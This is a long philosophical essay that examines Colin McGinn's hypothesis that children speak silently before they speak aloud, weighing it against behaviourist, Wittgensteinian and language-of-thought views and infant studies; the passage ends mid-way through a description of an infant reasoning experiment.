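# Whether Inner Speech Comes Before Outer Speech, and What Verbal Reasoning Reveals About Thought

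## The claim that children speak silently before they speak aloud

Inner speech is the silent use of a natural language such as English, Japanese or American Sign Language. People also call it the little voice in the head, or thinking in words. Someone who runs through a shopping list without moving their lips is using inner speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) adds that people can often notice their own inner speech by introspection, but nobody else can notice it that way. Outer speech is language that others could perceive, whether spoken or signed. It includes private speech, which is talking aloud to oneself, as preschool children often do. Private speech isn't meant for an audience, but it counts as outer speech because others can hear it.

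It is hard to establish whether children first speak silently or aloud, because nobody would notice a child's first silent word. One influential answer, from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, is that children talk aloud to themselves and that this talk later goes silent. The philosopher Colin McGinn proposed something close to the reverse in *Learning Language*, a short essay on his blog. He suggested that children first learn to speak silently, and only later connect that silent language to the mouth or the hands. That posting is undated, but the blog carries the same text as *A Model of Language Acquisition*, posted on May 31, 2021.

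### The steps of the model

McGinn starts from a common picture in psycholinguistics. A child begins life with a universal grammar, an innate outline of the form that any human language can take. The child hears adults talk, works out the rules of their particular language, stores these rules in memory along with a stock of words, and at some point starts to talk. Psychologists call the learning stage internalization because something outside the child, in this case other people's speech, becomes part of how the child's mind works. Externalization is the later stage, in which the child expresses this inner ability through the body.

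McGinn adds a step in which the child, having heard and stored words, learns to speak inwardly before speaking aloud. The child silently puts words together for itself and performs what philosophers call speech acts, such as asserting something or asking a question. The child links this silent skill to a sensorimotor system, meaning a working pair of senses and muscles, only after learning it. The pair is hearing and the mouth for most children, and sight and the hands for deaf children who sign.

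Suppose a baby often hears the word "dog" when the family dog walks in. On the usual view, the baby stores the word, comes to understand it, and one day says it. If McGinn is right, the baby goes through a period before saying the word aloud when it sees the dog and silently says "dog" to itself, and perhaps silently tries the word out alongside other words.

McGinn allows that the process could in principle stop there, leaving someone with a language for thinking and none for communicating. Even this person would have needed adults who talked. In a reply to a reader of another essay, *Is Language in the Head?*, McGinn granted that probably nobody could teach a language used purely for thought, though a person might still acquire one through experience and innate endowment. So the claim is that a child's inner speech comes before the child's own outer speech, but after the speech of other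 people.

McGinn starts from universal grammar, which is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* explains that critics such as Michael Tomasello accept that infants have complex, innately structured minds but deny that any innate system is dedicated to acquiring language. McGinn's further claim that children speak silently first does not really depend on who is right, because a child who learned grammar with general-purpose abilities could still practice it silently before using it with anyone.

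### Why McGinn thinks memory is not enough

McGinn argues that some kinds of learning involve more than storing information, and that the learner also becomes able to do something inwardly. This is a reply to the objection that a child who remembers the words and the rules has what it needs to talk, and so may not need a silent rehearsal stage. McGinn offers three comparisons to make the reply plausible.

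One comparison is with mental imagery. A person sees an object, later forms an image of it, and draws the object from that image. The image is a layer between seeing and drawing. Music is a closer match because its inner layer is plainly something people do. A listener who remembers a tune can run through it silently at will. McGinn regards this as a performance in its own right, since a person can whistle in the head as well as with the mouth. A violin student who could never hear or rehearse the music inwardly would presumably lack something important. The last comparison is with conscience. A child hears and remembers its parents' commands, but moral development also requires the child to start commanding itself. McGinn's example is the superego, the part of the mind that Freud thought consisted of parental commands taken inward, though McGinn does not rely on the details of Freud's theory.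 McGinn contrasts all of these with the dates of battles and the capitals of countries, which people merely memorize.

The comparisons show that inner action is a real category and that learning involves more than storage, but they are much weaker evidence that the inner stage comes first. Violin students make sounds on the violin from the first lesson, and their inner hearing presumably improves along with their playing. McGinn says only that learning an instrument typically involves inner performance, not when that performance begins. The example of conscience doesn't fit the claim either, because nothing in it corresponds to the final outward step. In drawing from memory, the inner stage does come first, but it is an image of one particular object, and the skill of drawing may have developed long before.

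The contrast with rote memory is also less clear than McGinn needs. People memorizing a list of dates tend to recite it to themselves. On Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, people retain a short series of words or numbers by repeating the items in inner speech, in a "phonological loop." If so, some remembering already includes inner speech, and a silent word in a baby's head might be part of storing the word rather than a later stage.

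A deeper difficulty is that McGinn's third step requires the child to perform real speech acts silently, and inner speech may not be actual speech. It seems to involve images of the sounds of words. Just as an image of a duck is not a duck, an image of someone saying "It's raining" would not be an assertion that it is raining. Many philosophers nonetheless think that inner speech is actual speech. Sam Wilkinson argues that a person can use imagery to make a genuine assertion, just as imagery can be a component of remembering or judging. Daniel Gregory compared inner speech to an actor's ordinary conversation, and merely imagined speech to the same actor's lines on stage, although he no longer thinks that inner speech is actual speech.

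In his 2020 essay *Internal Language and Consciousness*, McGinn asked whether the words of inner speech consist of images of one's own outer speech. If they did, a child would probably have to talk aloud before it could talk silently, because it would need experience of its own voice to form the images. The claim that silent speech comes first seems easier to defend if a child can form its silent words from other people's voices, or if inner words are not images.

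### Coming earlier and being a cause

McGinn makes two claims that need different evidence. The precedence claim is that inner speech develops before outer speech in children. The enablement claim is that inner speech helps cause outer speech to develop. McGinn calls inner speech "the mechanism whereby outer speech develops."

Children could speak silently before they speak aloud without the silent speech enabling them to talk. Children generally walk before they read, but walking does not teach them to read. Babies might name things silently at ten months and aloud at twelve only because they take longer to control their mouths, and the silent naming might contribute nothing. To support the enablement claim, researchers would have to show that silent practice helps children learn to talk. The ideal test would involve children who cannot speak inwardly but whose hearing, memory and mouths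 work normally. If they learned to talk at the usual age, that would be strong evidence against enablement.

McGinn argues for enablement mostly on the grounds that it would be a sensible way to build the ability. The child would master the language first, without worrying about how to express it, and then look for a way to connect it to the body. This does split a hard job into two easier ones. But children may not learn the way an engineer would choose, and practicing aloud has the advantage that other people respond.

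He also argues from what language is for. If language is mainly a medium of thought, as Noam Chomsky holds, then silent speech is its natural form and speaking aloud is a late addition. People would need a language to improve their thinking even if they never had anything to say to each other, so a child might as well acquire language for thinking first. I put little weight on this as an argument about timing, since a one-year-old depends on other people for nearly everything it wants and so also has urgent reasons to communicate.

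Chomsky's view in any case differs from McGinn's. McGinn's *A Philosophy of Psychology* describes Chomsky as proposing an internal language system that is connected first to thought and only later to the systems that produce speech. Such a system is competence, or knowledge of a language, whereas inner speech is performance, or the use of that knowledge. McGinn draws this distinction himself in *Is Language in the Head?*, where he calls inner speech just another manifestation of language. A child could therefore have a rich internal grammar before it talks without ever having spoken silently to itself.

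It is also unclear how much silent language the child is supposed to have. On a modest reading, each word or construction goes through a silent phase before the child says it. McGinn's phrase about first mastering language internally suggests a stronger reading, on which a baby who speaks only single words already has a well-developed silent language. He leans toward this reading in *Speechless Language*, where he suggests that humans have two innate language faculties, one cognitive and one sensory-motor, and that the cognitive one may develop faster because it does not have to wait for the muscles. It might be more "adult" than the child's audible speech, and it "may permit inner speech before the onset of outer speech." He adds that nobody can tell when the inner faculty develops just by watching the outer one. That is fair, but it also means that a baby's halting first words are not evidence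 for a fluent inner language.

McGinn calls the model an empirical hypothesis and says he does not know whether it is true of actual children. He claims only that it is at least as plausible in advance as its rivals. He expects behaviorist prejudice, psychology's old suspicion of anything nobody can observe, to count unfairly against it.

### A learned language and an innate one

According to McGinn, the child internalizes outer speech to help it think, "employing a language of thought." Readers could confuse this with Mentalese, which is what philosophers usually mean by the phrase. Mentalese is a hypothetical innate mental code with sentence-like structure, associated above all with Jerry Fodor. It is different from every language that people speak or sign, and if it exists, a child in Osaka and a child in Leeds both have it. In McGinn's model, the child learns its silent language from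 the adults around it, so the child in Osaka would speak inwardly in Japanese and the child in Leeds in English.

McGinn does not always distinguish the two. In *Speechless Language* he uses the same phrase for a language that might exist separately from the language of communication and might not share its grammar, which sounds much more like Fodor's idea.

An experiment showing that babies reason before they talk would support McGinn's model only if it also showed that they reason in words of the language they have been hearing. They might instead be reasoning in Mentalese, or without any language. If Mentalese exists, one of McGinn's reasons for putting inner speech first is weaker, because the child already has a medium to think in. Silent English might still help, for instance by keeping words in working memory, but the child would not need it to start thinking.

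### Three possible orders

McGinn mentions two alternatives to his own order. The first, which is roughly Vygotsky's view, is that children develop inner speech by internalizing their own outer speech. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had observed in the 1920s that young children talk aloud to themselves, and Vygotsky offered evidence that this talk turns into inner speech, though Gregory has since questioned that evidence. McGinn also speaks of internalization, but in his model children internalize other people's speech. The second alternative is that inner and outer speech develop together, with neither preceding or enabling the other.

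McGinn does not work out what we should expect to find if inner speech came first, or if outer speech did. The table lists these predictions for three kinds of evidence. In silent naming, which psychologists call implicit naming, seeing an object activates the sound of its name in someone's mind without anyone saying it.

| Order | Infants' silent naming | People who can hear but have never been able to speak | Children's self-directed talk |
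|---|---|---|---|
| Inner first | Begins before infants can say the names | Inner speech develops; only the outward step is missing | Silent self-talk exists before the audible kind |
| Outer first, then internalized | Begins only after children have been talking for some time | Little or no inner speech, unless signing or some other outward form replaces the voice | Audible self-talk comes first and gives way to silent speech |
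| Both in tandem | Begins at about the same age as spoken naming | Inner speech can develop, since it does not depend on the voice | Audible and silent self-talk grow together |

Silent naming is the clearest test of timing because the three expected dates differ. It is a weaker test of McGinn's full model, which requires the baby to be saying something. If a name comes to mind automatically when a baby sees a dog, the baby may only be remembering it.

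McGinn says that people who can hear but cannot speak will naturally acquire a language by internalizing what they hear, though he cites no cases. If these people also have normal inner speech, that would count against the view that inner speech must begin as outer speech. It would not favor McGinn over the tandem view, on which losing the voice need not affect inner speech. Researchers would also have to test for inner speech directly, since understanding what others say is a different ability from saying things silently.

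For actual children, McGinn suggests watching for self-directed monologue or signs of internal contemplation. Neither would do much to settle whether inner speech comes first. An audible monologue is private speech, so the child is already talking aloud, and Vygotsky would expect that too. A baby gazing thoughtfully at a toy may well be thinking, but an observer can't tell from the gaze whether the thought contains words.

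## Behaviourist objections to a silent first language

McGinn expects behaviorist prejudice to count against his model, but he does not say what a behaviorist would object to. He writes that being contrary to the behaviorist tradition "is surely a mark of truth," but a claim can contradict behaviorism and still be false. The writers who held that outer speech comes first also had arguments, some of which do not depend on behaviorism.

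Behaviourism covers several views. The American psychologist John B. Watson, who launched it in 1913, wanted psychologists to study only what an observer could record. In philosophy the word usually means the view that mental states are dispositions to behave in certain ways, which is roughly how McGinn defined it in a 2020 post, *Behaviorism Re-Refuted*. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who raised some of the hardest questions about purely silent speech, did not accept the label. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagines someone asking whether he is a behaviourist in disguise, and answers that he does not wish to deny mental processes.

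### Thinking as small muscle movements

If silent speech is ordinary speech with movements too small to see, children presumably learn the large movements first and shrink them later. Watson seemed to hold this view of silent speech in an early textbook. Otis (1920), in *Do We Think*, quoted the textbook's claim that "thought is the action of language mechanisms" and pointed out that the textbook defined these mechanisms as muscles.

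Watson soon backed down. In *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms* (1920), he blamed his own loose writing and proposed instead that a person thinks with the whole body. He argued that most people rely heavily on the larynx and throat because they have practiced talking so much, while deaf people who sign think with their fingers, hands and faces, and someone who has lost their larynx uses other muscles. He suggested tying down a deaf person's arms and fingers and giving them an arithmetic problem, though as far as he knew nobody had tried it.

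Watson's best evidence came from unpublished recordings by his colleague Karl Lashley, who built a device that traced movements of the tongue. When people whispered a sentence and then merely thought it, the two tracings had the same shape and differed only in size. When they did other work in between, the tracings no longer matched. Watson's explanation was that muscles can produce the same word in many ways, just as people can write a word while holding the pen in a dozen ways. He may be right, but then the recordings are weak evidence for his view, since he would have accepted either a match or a mismatch. The matching tracings may show only that the tongue tends to repeat a movement it has just made.

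A much better test came in 1947, from doctors who were not trying to test Watson. Curare is a plant poison that paralyzes the muscles. Stoelting, Graf and Vietra explain in *Dimethyl Ether of d-Tubocurarine Iodide as an Adjunct to Anesthesia* that doctors had long known it blocks nerve impulses where nerve meets muscle, and that anesthetists were using it to relax patients' abdominal muscles. They needed to know whether the drug also dulled the mind, because a paralyzed patient cannot complain. Scott Smith, an anesthesiologist, volunteered to find out, and he and his colleagues published the result as *The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine*.

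Smith took no anesthetic. His colleagues gave him about two and a half times the dose of the drug that stops a person breathing, and kept him alive with artificial respiration. He answered questions with small signals until he was completely paralyzed and could no longer respond. When the drug wore off, he reported that he had been fully conscious throughout, and he could recount what people had said and done around him. His brain's electrical activity had stayed normal.

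Smith could still follow what was going on while curare paralyzed the muscles of speech, which is strong evidence against the view that thinking consists of movements in those muscles. Watson distrusted people's reports about their own minds, but the others in the room could check what Smith remembered against what had happened. The revised theory is harder to refute because Watson also counted the glands and the muscles of the gut as part of the thinking body, and curare does not paralyze these, though it is hard to see how a gland could keep track of an English sentence.

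The experiment is compatible with much of the behaviourist view. Since curare acts where nerves meet muscles, Smith's brain may still have been sending commands to his mouth, and inner speech may consist partly of such commands. Remembering a question is also different from talking to oneself, so the experiment is better evidence of consciousness without movement than of inner speech without movement. Even if Smith's inner speech needed no muscles in adulthood, he may have acquired it as a child by first talking aloud.

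*The Brain Differentially Prepares Inner and Overt Speech Production* (Stephan, Saalbach and Rossi, 2020) bears on Watson's assumption that inner speech is a quieter form of outer speech. In the study, 46 adults named pictures aloud or silently, and a speech bubble or thought bubble told them which to do before each picture appeared. Several brain regions were more active when people named pictures aloud, as Watson might have expected. But electrical recordings showed a larger negative signal for silent naming, even before people knew which picture they would have to name. Stephan and colleagues think this difference reflects the brain actively inhibiting speech.

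If so, adults, at least, need effort to keep from speaking. Inner speech then seems more like a skill people add to talking than the natural starting point McGinn describes. But the participants were switching between naming aloud and naming silently, so they always had a spoken answer to hold back. A baby that had not yet learned to say words would have no spoken answer to suppress.

### Whether children must first talk aloud

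Watson also made a claim about development that does not depend on his theory of muscles. In *The Unconscious of the Behaviorist*, he writes that all the children he had observed "think aloud at first." In his account, adults find this annoying and make the child stop, but the child carries on under its breath. Having lost its audience, the child invents one and starts talking to "itself" much as it talks to a doll. Vygotsky, who was not a behaviorist, also put outer speech first.

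However, Watson could only have observed audible speech. If every child named things silently for two months before talking, an observer would still hear the child's first words, then its chatter to itself, then the chatter fading. Watson's observation is good evidence that some self-directed talk goes silent, but it does not show whether anything silent came before the talk.

In his 1920 paper, Watson argues against assuming hidden beginnings. He imagines giving a friend a gold cigarette case that opens only with a secret spring. The friend fumbles with it for two minutes, takes it into another room alone, and returns half an hour later with the case open and undamaged. Watson says we should assume that the friend went on fumbling in much the same way. He thinks the same applies to silent thinking. We have heard people reason aloud, so when they go quiet and then produce an answer, we should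 assume that they went on reasoning in much the same way.

This argument is sensible for adults, but it works less well for a baby that has never spoken, because there is no earlier speech to observe. It does suggest the sort of evidence McGinn needs, such as a result that a baby could hardly have produced without silent words.

Watson's account of how children learn words is also compatible with McGinn's view. Watson describes a boy who pants and sweats his way up a hill while his mother says, "Steep, isn't it?" At another hill she says the same thing and suggests going round. Eventually the sight of a hill calls up the word "steep" in him, and the word makes him turn aside. The boy learns by hearing his mother speak as he encounters the hills. Watson would no doubt have assumed that the boy also said "steep" aloud at some point, but he never mentions it, and his explanation doesn't require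 it.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the stronger claim that children cannot talk silently to themselves until they have learned to talk intelligently aloud and have heard and understood other people doing so. He calls silent self-talk a trick that takes time and effort to acquire. McGinn agrees that children must first understand other people's speech, but denies that they must first learn to talk aloud themselves.

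Many readers take Ryle for a behaviorist, a reputation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* describes. He objected that philosophers had treated silence as essential to thinking. A boy who does sums aloud is thinking just as much as one who does them in his head. Ryle concludes that we should not find it mysterious that people make their thoughts public, since keeping them private takes "a special artifice." His objection was not that silent speech is unobservable. *Gilbert Ryle's Secret Grotto* (2007), a blog post, collects passages in which he accepts silent monologues, tunes in the head and private visual images.

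Ryle's evidence that people must learn to talk aloud before they can talk silently is an analogy with reading. He says that people did not learn to read silently until the Middle Ages, and that a boy still has to read aloud before he can read under his breath. Even if this is right, an obvious explanation is that teachers make children read aloud to check that they are reading correctly, which has nothing to do with what silent reading requires. But parents do not have to hear a baby talk to teach it to understand "Where's your nose?" The best test of Ryle's claim would be people who understand speech and have never been able to talk.

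Another of Ryle's arguments might seem to threaten McGinn more seriously. Ryle attacks the idea that people can act intelligently only by first thinking the right thoughts, as if a chef had to recite the recipe silently before cooking. Thinking of the right recipe is itself something a person can do well or badly. If doing it well required an earlier thought, that thought would require another, and nobody would ever start cooking.

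So McGinn should not claim that speaking aloud is intelligent only because a silent sentence came first, and the enablement claim does not require him to. A child could learn to use words silently, and that practice could help it learn to talk, without the child having to rehearse each later remark. The silent stage also needs no earlier inner stage to explain it, since the child learned the words from other people.

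Ryle's remark about babbling does raise a problem for McGinn. People can repeat jingles in their heads without thinking about anything, just as they can aloud. A baby might have "dog" running through its head the way an adult has an advertising tune. The word would be silent and English, but nobody would call it an assertion that there is a dog in the room. Unlike an adult, a baby can't tell us whether it meant what it said to itself.

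### How a child could learn without a listener

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner had a better reason than Watson for thinking that speech must start out loud. On his theory, people learn to act through reinforcers, which are consequences that make an action more likely in future. Pushing a door has its effect directly, but asking for milk works only if somebody hears and brings it. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *VB Study Guide* (2021) explains that this is how Skinner distinguished verbal behavior from direct action on the physical world. He also required that listeners have learned to respond in ways that reinforce the speaker, according to a passage quoted in the Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*.

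Skinner (1957) argues in *Verbal Behavior* that learned behavior almost always begins in a form that affects the outside world, because otherwise nothing would reinforce it. A child who says "milk" silently, for example, doesn't get any. Some behavior later becomes covert, meaning that other people can't observe it. Talking silently is easier than talking aloud, and it avoids punishment from people who are tired of listening or who might learn a secret. Skinner thought avoiding punishment was the more important reason, because many people who live alone gradually start talking to themselves out loud, even though talking silently would still be easier.

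The curare experiment does not weaken this argument, because Skinner did not identify silent speech with muscle movement. He noticed that people can usually think "bubble, bubble" with their mouths wide open, and that experienced lecturers seem able to think one thing while saying another. His question was how people learn a response, wherever in the body it occurs.

McGinn's defenders could start with an exception that Skinner himself allowed, which is that people automatically reinforce some of their own responses. The introduction to the 2020 edition of *Verbal Behavior* gives the example of someone who has never played a harp trying to pick out "Yankee Doodle." The player doesn't need applause for the right notes, because they can hear the tune getting closer. Similarly, a child who recognizes a word when others say it can learn to say it alone by listening to its own attempts.

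It is less clear that this works in silence. A harpist who plucks the wrong string can hear the mistake, because the sound doesn't depend on which note the harpist meant to play. But a baby's silent word seems to come from the same memory that the baby would use to check it. If the baby has misremembered "dog" as "gog," it will silently say "gog" and find that this matches. Extending the exception this far also creates a problem for Skinner. As Noam Chomsky explains in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, his well-known attack on the book, Skinner wanted to describe language using notions such as reinforcement that had a reasonably clear meaning in animal experiments. If nobody can observe either the response or the reward, it is not clear what "reinforcement" still means.

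A more promising source of feedback is comprehension, or understanding a word when someone else uses it. For example, a father asks his baby, "Where's the ball?" If the baby looks at the ball, the father smiles and rolls it over. If the baby looks at the cup, the father points to the ball and asks again. His reactions teach the baby which word goes with which object, even though the baby has said nothing.

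This trains the baby to go from the word to the ball, but naming the ball requires going from the ball to the word. Adults can unknowingly give feedback on this too. Suppose a baby sees a cow, silently says "dog," and then hears its mother say "cow." The baby learns that its prediction was wrong, even though its mother was not responding to the silent word. It can even catch the slip from "dog" to "gog" this way, provided it can hear the difference between its own silent word and hers.

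So Skinner was wrong if he thought that only a listener's response could shape a word. The reply works best for the names of familiar things, because adults say these names often and at the right moments. It works less well for the stronger version of McGinn's model, in which a baby puts silent sentences together before it can talk. A baby that silently builds "dog ball want" may wait a long time before hearing anyone express exactly that thought. It could still learn a lot about word order from the sentences it hears, but it would get few direct corrections of the ones it makes up.

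The appeal to comprehension may also weaken McGinn's own case. If a baby can learn so much through comprehension, it may not need to say words silently to learn them. The baby in the first example simply understood "ball" better after its father's reaction. McGinn would have to show that silently producing the word adds something.

Skinner also objects to the enablement claim. He says that a covert response, if it occurs, "is in no sense the cause of the overt." He thinks the causes of speech lie mostly in the speaker's surroundings and history, and that we explain very little by saying that someone first said the same thing inwardly. But he also says that when people do sums in their heads, we often have to infer silent steps to connect the question to the answer. If a silent step can lead to the right answer in arithmetic, silent practice could presumably lead a child to its first spoken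 words. The practice would have causes of its own, such as hearing adults talk, but it could still be a cause of speech, since nearly everything we call a cause has earlier causes.

### Learning what a thought is

Another American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars, is easy to mistake for an opponent of McGinn's. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he imagines ancestors who can talk about public objects and about what people do and say, but not about thoughts. A genius called Jones notices that people behave intelligently even when they are quiet. He proposes that something rather like speech goes on inside them and sometimes ends in talking aloud. He teaches the others to apply this theory to themselves, and with practice they come to report their own thoughts without first looking at what they are doing.

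In this story, people get the concept of a thought by extending the concept of speech, so they understand outer speech before they understand thought. But if Jones's theory is true, people were already thinking before he proposed it. Similarly, people may have needed to know about pumps before they could describe the heart as one, but hearts were already pumping blood. A child who learns what "think" means at three, by comparing thinking with talking, might already have been silently naming things at one.

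The order in which children acquire concepts of the mind is therefore little evidence about whether inner speech comes before outer speech. Sellars is more relevant to what McGinn means by silent "speech." Jones borrowed some features of talking for his theory and left out others, such as the movement of a tongue. Similarly, when an adult asserts something, other people can rely on it and complain if it turns out to be false, but they can't do either when a baby silently says "dog." McGinn needs to explain which features of assertion remain, and being true or false of what the baby sees seems a good candidate.

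Christopher Gauker holds that inner speech is real speech and sharply distinguishes it from the sounds people seem to hear in their heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this version of the view to Sellars. This version would suit McGinn, since a baby could then speak inwardly without first having heard its own voice say the words.

### Whether anyone could speak only inwardly

Wittgenstein asked in section 344 of *Philosophical Investigations* whether we could imagine people who never spoke an audible language but still said things to themselves. He argued that although we all talk silently some of the time, it doesn't follow that people could do so all the time. People sometimes disobey orders, but if nobody had ever obeyed one, there would be no such thing as giving an order.

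Wittgenstein's question about a whole people without audible language does not count against McGinn's model as it stands, because the model does not require such a people. In the model, the silent baby gets its words from parents who speak aloud.

Wittgenstein's second point in the same section does apply to the baby. He says that we describe people as talking to themselves only if they can speak "in the ordinary sense of the words," and that we judge whether they are doing so by what they tell us and by the rest of their behavior. A baby that has not started talking can't tell us anything. If Wittgenstein is right, the claim that the baby silently said "dog" may be unclear rather than false.

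But his own example suggests that understanding matters more than making sounds. He says that we do not describe a parrot as talking to itself, even though a parrot can say words aloud. It presumably lacks an understanding of what it says. A baby that reliably looks at the dog when it hears "dog" understands the word at least partly, although it can't yet say it. "The rest of his behavior" might also come to include reactions that nobody had thought to measure in Wittgenstein's time. If a baby's reaction to a picture depended on what the picture's name sounds like, it would be reasonable to say that the name had come to mind. Claiming that the baby had *said* the name to itself would go further, and Wittgenstein could fairly ask what the word "said" adds.

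He was also suspicious of what people remember about their minds before they had language. In section 342 he discusses Ballard, a deaf man whose recollections the American psychologist William James had quoted in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to show that people can think without speech. As a boy, Ballard communicated with his family through gestures and pantomime. He remembered going on rides two or three years before his first lessons in written language and asking himself how the world came into being.

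Wittgenstein wonders whether Ballard could be sure that "How came the world into being?" was the right translation of the wordless thought he remembered having as a deaf boy. He does not accuse Ballard of misremembering, but says he would not know what to conclude about Ballard's past from such memories. His doubt seems fair, because Ballard supplied the sentence as an adult and could not go back to check whether the boy had wondered exactly that or had felt a vaguer puzzlement about the sky and the fields. In 1892 James published similar memories from another deaf man, Theophilus d'Estrella. This second account makes it less likely that Ballard was simply unusual, but d'Estrella was also describing his childhood in a language he had learned later.

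Even if Ballard remembered perfectly, he would not be an example of what McGinn describes. The boy had learned no English, so he could not have been asking himself his question in English. His case would be evidence that people can think about difficult matters without a natural language. McGinn should also conclude from it that nobody could establish that babies speak silently by asking adults to remember doing it.

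Wittgenstein's best-known argument in this area is about private language, but it does not count against English that a baby uses only in its head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that he meant a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know about, so that nobody else could possibly understand it. A diary in a secret code is not private in this sense, because somebody could in principle break the code. A baby's silent English is even less private. The word "dog" means dogs, and the baby learned it from its parents, who would understand it at once if they could hear it.

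The argument depends on whether a speaker can make mistakes. If I invent a word for a sensation that only I can know about, and I am the only judge of whether I use it correctly, then whatever seems right to me will be right, and the word does not mean anything. But when the baby silently calls a cow "dog," it has made a mistake, even if nobody ever finds out, because English speakers do not use the word that way.

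## Whether children think in a language before they learn one

McGinn's baby learns its silent English from its parents, so it must already be able to think well enough to learn. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that this earlier thinking also takes place in a language, an innate one called Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of Mentalese words for whales and mammals, which combine into a sentence meaning that whales are mammals. Mentalese resembles English in this respect, but it has no sounds.

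### Learning the word "chair"

Fodor's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Children learn what words mean.
2. To learn what a word means, a child forms hypotheses about which things the word applies to and tests them against what people say.
3. To form a hypothesis, the child must be able to represent it in its mind.
4. The child can't represent the hypothesis using the word it is trying to learn, and a child learning its first words has no other English words to use.
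5. So the child already has a way of representing things that is not English and can express what the English word means.
6. If the child had learned this earlier system in the same way, it would have needed a still earlier one. So at least one such system is innate.

Fodor's example was "is a chair." He thought a learner has to arrive at a rule of the form "'x is a chair' is true if and only if x is G," where G is an expression in Mentalese. Suppose a girl hears her father say "chair" as he pulls out a brown wooden chair. She guesses that the word applies to brown wooden things, but then he calls the table a "table." She next guesses that it applies to things people sit on, until her mother calls the sofa a "sofa." Her third guess, a seat with a back for one person, fits everything her parents have said. The girl needed a different G for each guess. Her parents' remarks helped her choose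 between the guesses, but on Fodor's view they could not have given her the ability to form those guesses.

In a later passage quoted by Japola-DesVergnes (2013), Fodor generalized this to all concept learning, treating each trial as evidence for or against a hypothesis about what the concept represents.

How much must be innate depends on whether the meaning of "chair" has parts. If it does, the girl needs only the ideas of a seat, a back and one person, and a way of combining them. Fodor doubted that most words have definitions like this, and he became notorious for concluding that a vast number of concepts are innate. Many people have rejected the whole theory because of that conclusion, but someone could accept that a small stock of ideas is innate without accepting that the idea of a chair is.

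The argument applies equally to silent words. A child who silently says "chair" and means it also had to learn what the word means.

### Whether Fodor's argument works

An old objection is that Fodor explains how children learn one language by assuming another that also needs explaining. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, set this out as a dilemma. If children learn Mentalese the way they learn English, they need a third language to learn it in, and so on forever. If they get Mentalese some other way, perhaps they could get English that way too, without needing Mentalese.

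Fodor replied that children learn English but are born with Mentalese, so only English needs an explanation of how they learn it. This stops the regress, but Laurence and Margolis are uneasy about resting so much on innateness, which even many people sympathetic to a language of thought doubt. They reply instead that the regress objection doesn't affect other reasons to believe in a mental language, such as people's ability to reason about imaginary situations and cope with new ones. That seems right, but it means that the case for Mentalese has to rest largely on evidence about how people, including infants, reason.

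The second step of Fodor's argument is the easiest to deny. Infants pick up statistical patterns in what they see and hear, apparently without forming hypotheses. The girl might hear "chair" around chairs so often that she links the word to the object, while its weaker links to tables and sofas fade. Artificial neural networks learn in a broadly similar way, by adjusting the strengths of many connections, without being given a list of hypotheses first.

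Defenders of Mentalese point out that a neural network could implement a language of thought, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. But if training produced that language, the network acquired it without having another one to form hypotheses in. This would support the idea that thought is language-like but undermine Fodor's argument that the language must be innate.

The psychologist Susan Carey offers a more detailed alternative in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), and counting is her best-known example. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what most of the words mean. They hand over one toy when asked for one, but grab a handful when asked for any larger number. Over many months they learn what "two" means, and then "three." Eventually they realize that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. Carey argues that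 children at first can keep track of up to three or four objects and roughly compare larger quantities, but cannot represent exactly seven things, and that the memorized list gives them a structure for building concepts of larger exact numbers.

Fodor's side can reply that a child who notices this pattern must already be able to think "next" and "one more." Carey does not deny that the child starts with some innate ideas, so the dispute is over whether combining them creates a new power of thought or uses one the child already has. In her example, children recite the words aloud long before they understand them, so outer speech supplies part of the structure of a later thought. McGinn could answer that silent recitation would work equally well, but Carey's account gives no reason to think it comes first.

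### The theory since 2022

Fodor argued that psychologists' best theories already required Mentalese. In *The Best Game in Town* (2022), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the more modest claim that the language of thought often does better than rival explanations across many areas of research, including vision and reasoning in infants and animals.

They also listed six features to look for, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes. A language of thought has separate parts, like the phrase "red dog" and unlike a picture of a red dog. Each part stays the same when its role changes, so the thoughts "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" use the same symbol for Louise. The language applies predicates to things, producing thoughts that can be true or false. It has logical words such as "not" and "if," it lets people move automatically from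 premises to conclusions, and it can represent abstract matters such as justice. Some mental languages may lack a few of these features, and one mind may use several languages.

This makes the theory easier to test, but the features can be hard to detect. A mind without the word "not" could still represent a park with no rabbits by picturing an empty park. So researchers disagree about whether infants who seem to reason logically have "or" and "not" or use something simpler.

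### Reasoning by elimination in infants

If the keys are in either the coat or the car, and they aren't in the coat, they must be in the car. Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues, in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), tested whether 12- and 19-month-olds reason this way.

Infants watched a film in which two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll, disappeared behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible, so the infants could not tell which it was. Then the screen came down to show the umbrella, which meant the doll was in the cup. At the end the cup revealed either the doll or, impossibly, another umbrella. Researchers usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise. The 19-month-olds looked at the impossible ending for 10.5 seconds on average and at the possible one for 7.7, while the 12-month-olds looked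 for 7.6 and 6.2 seconds.

But in the impossible ending the infants also saw an umbrella twice in a row, and the repetition itself might have interested them. So the researchers made a version in which the ending that contradicted the inference showed two different objects. The infants still looked longer at that ending than at the other one, for 6.2 seconds versus 4.9 at 19 months and 6.1 versus 4.2 at 12 months. Each of these four experiments had 24 infants.

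When the umbrella reappeared, infants who hadn't seen which object went into the cup could now work out what it was. Their pupils widened more than those of infants who had seen the object go in. They also shifted their gaze from the umbrella to the cup in 71% of trials, compared with 50% for the other group.

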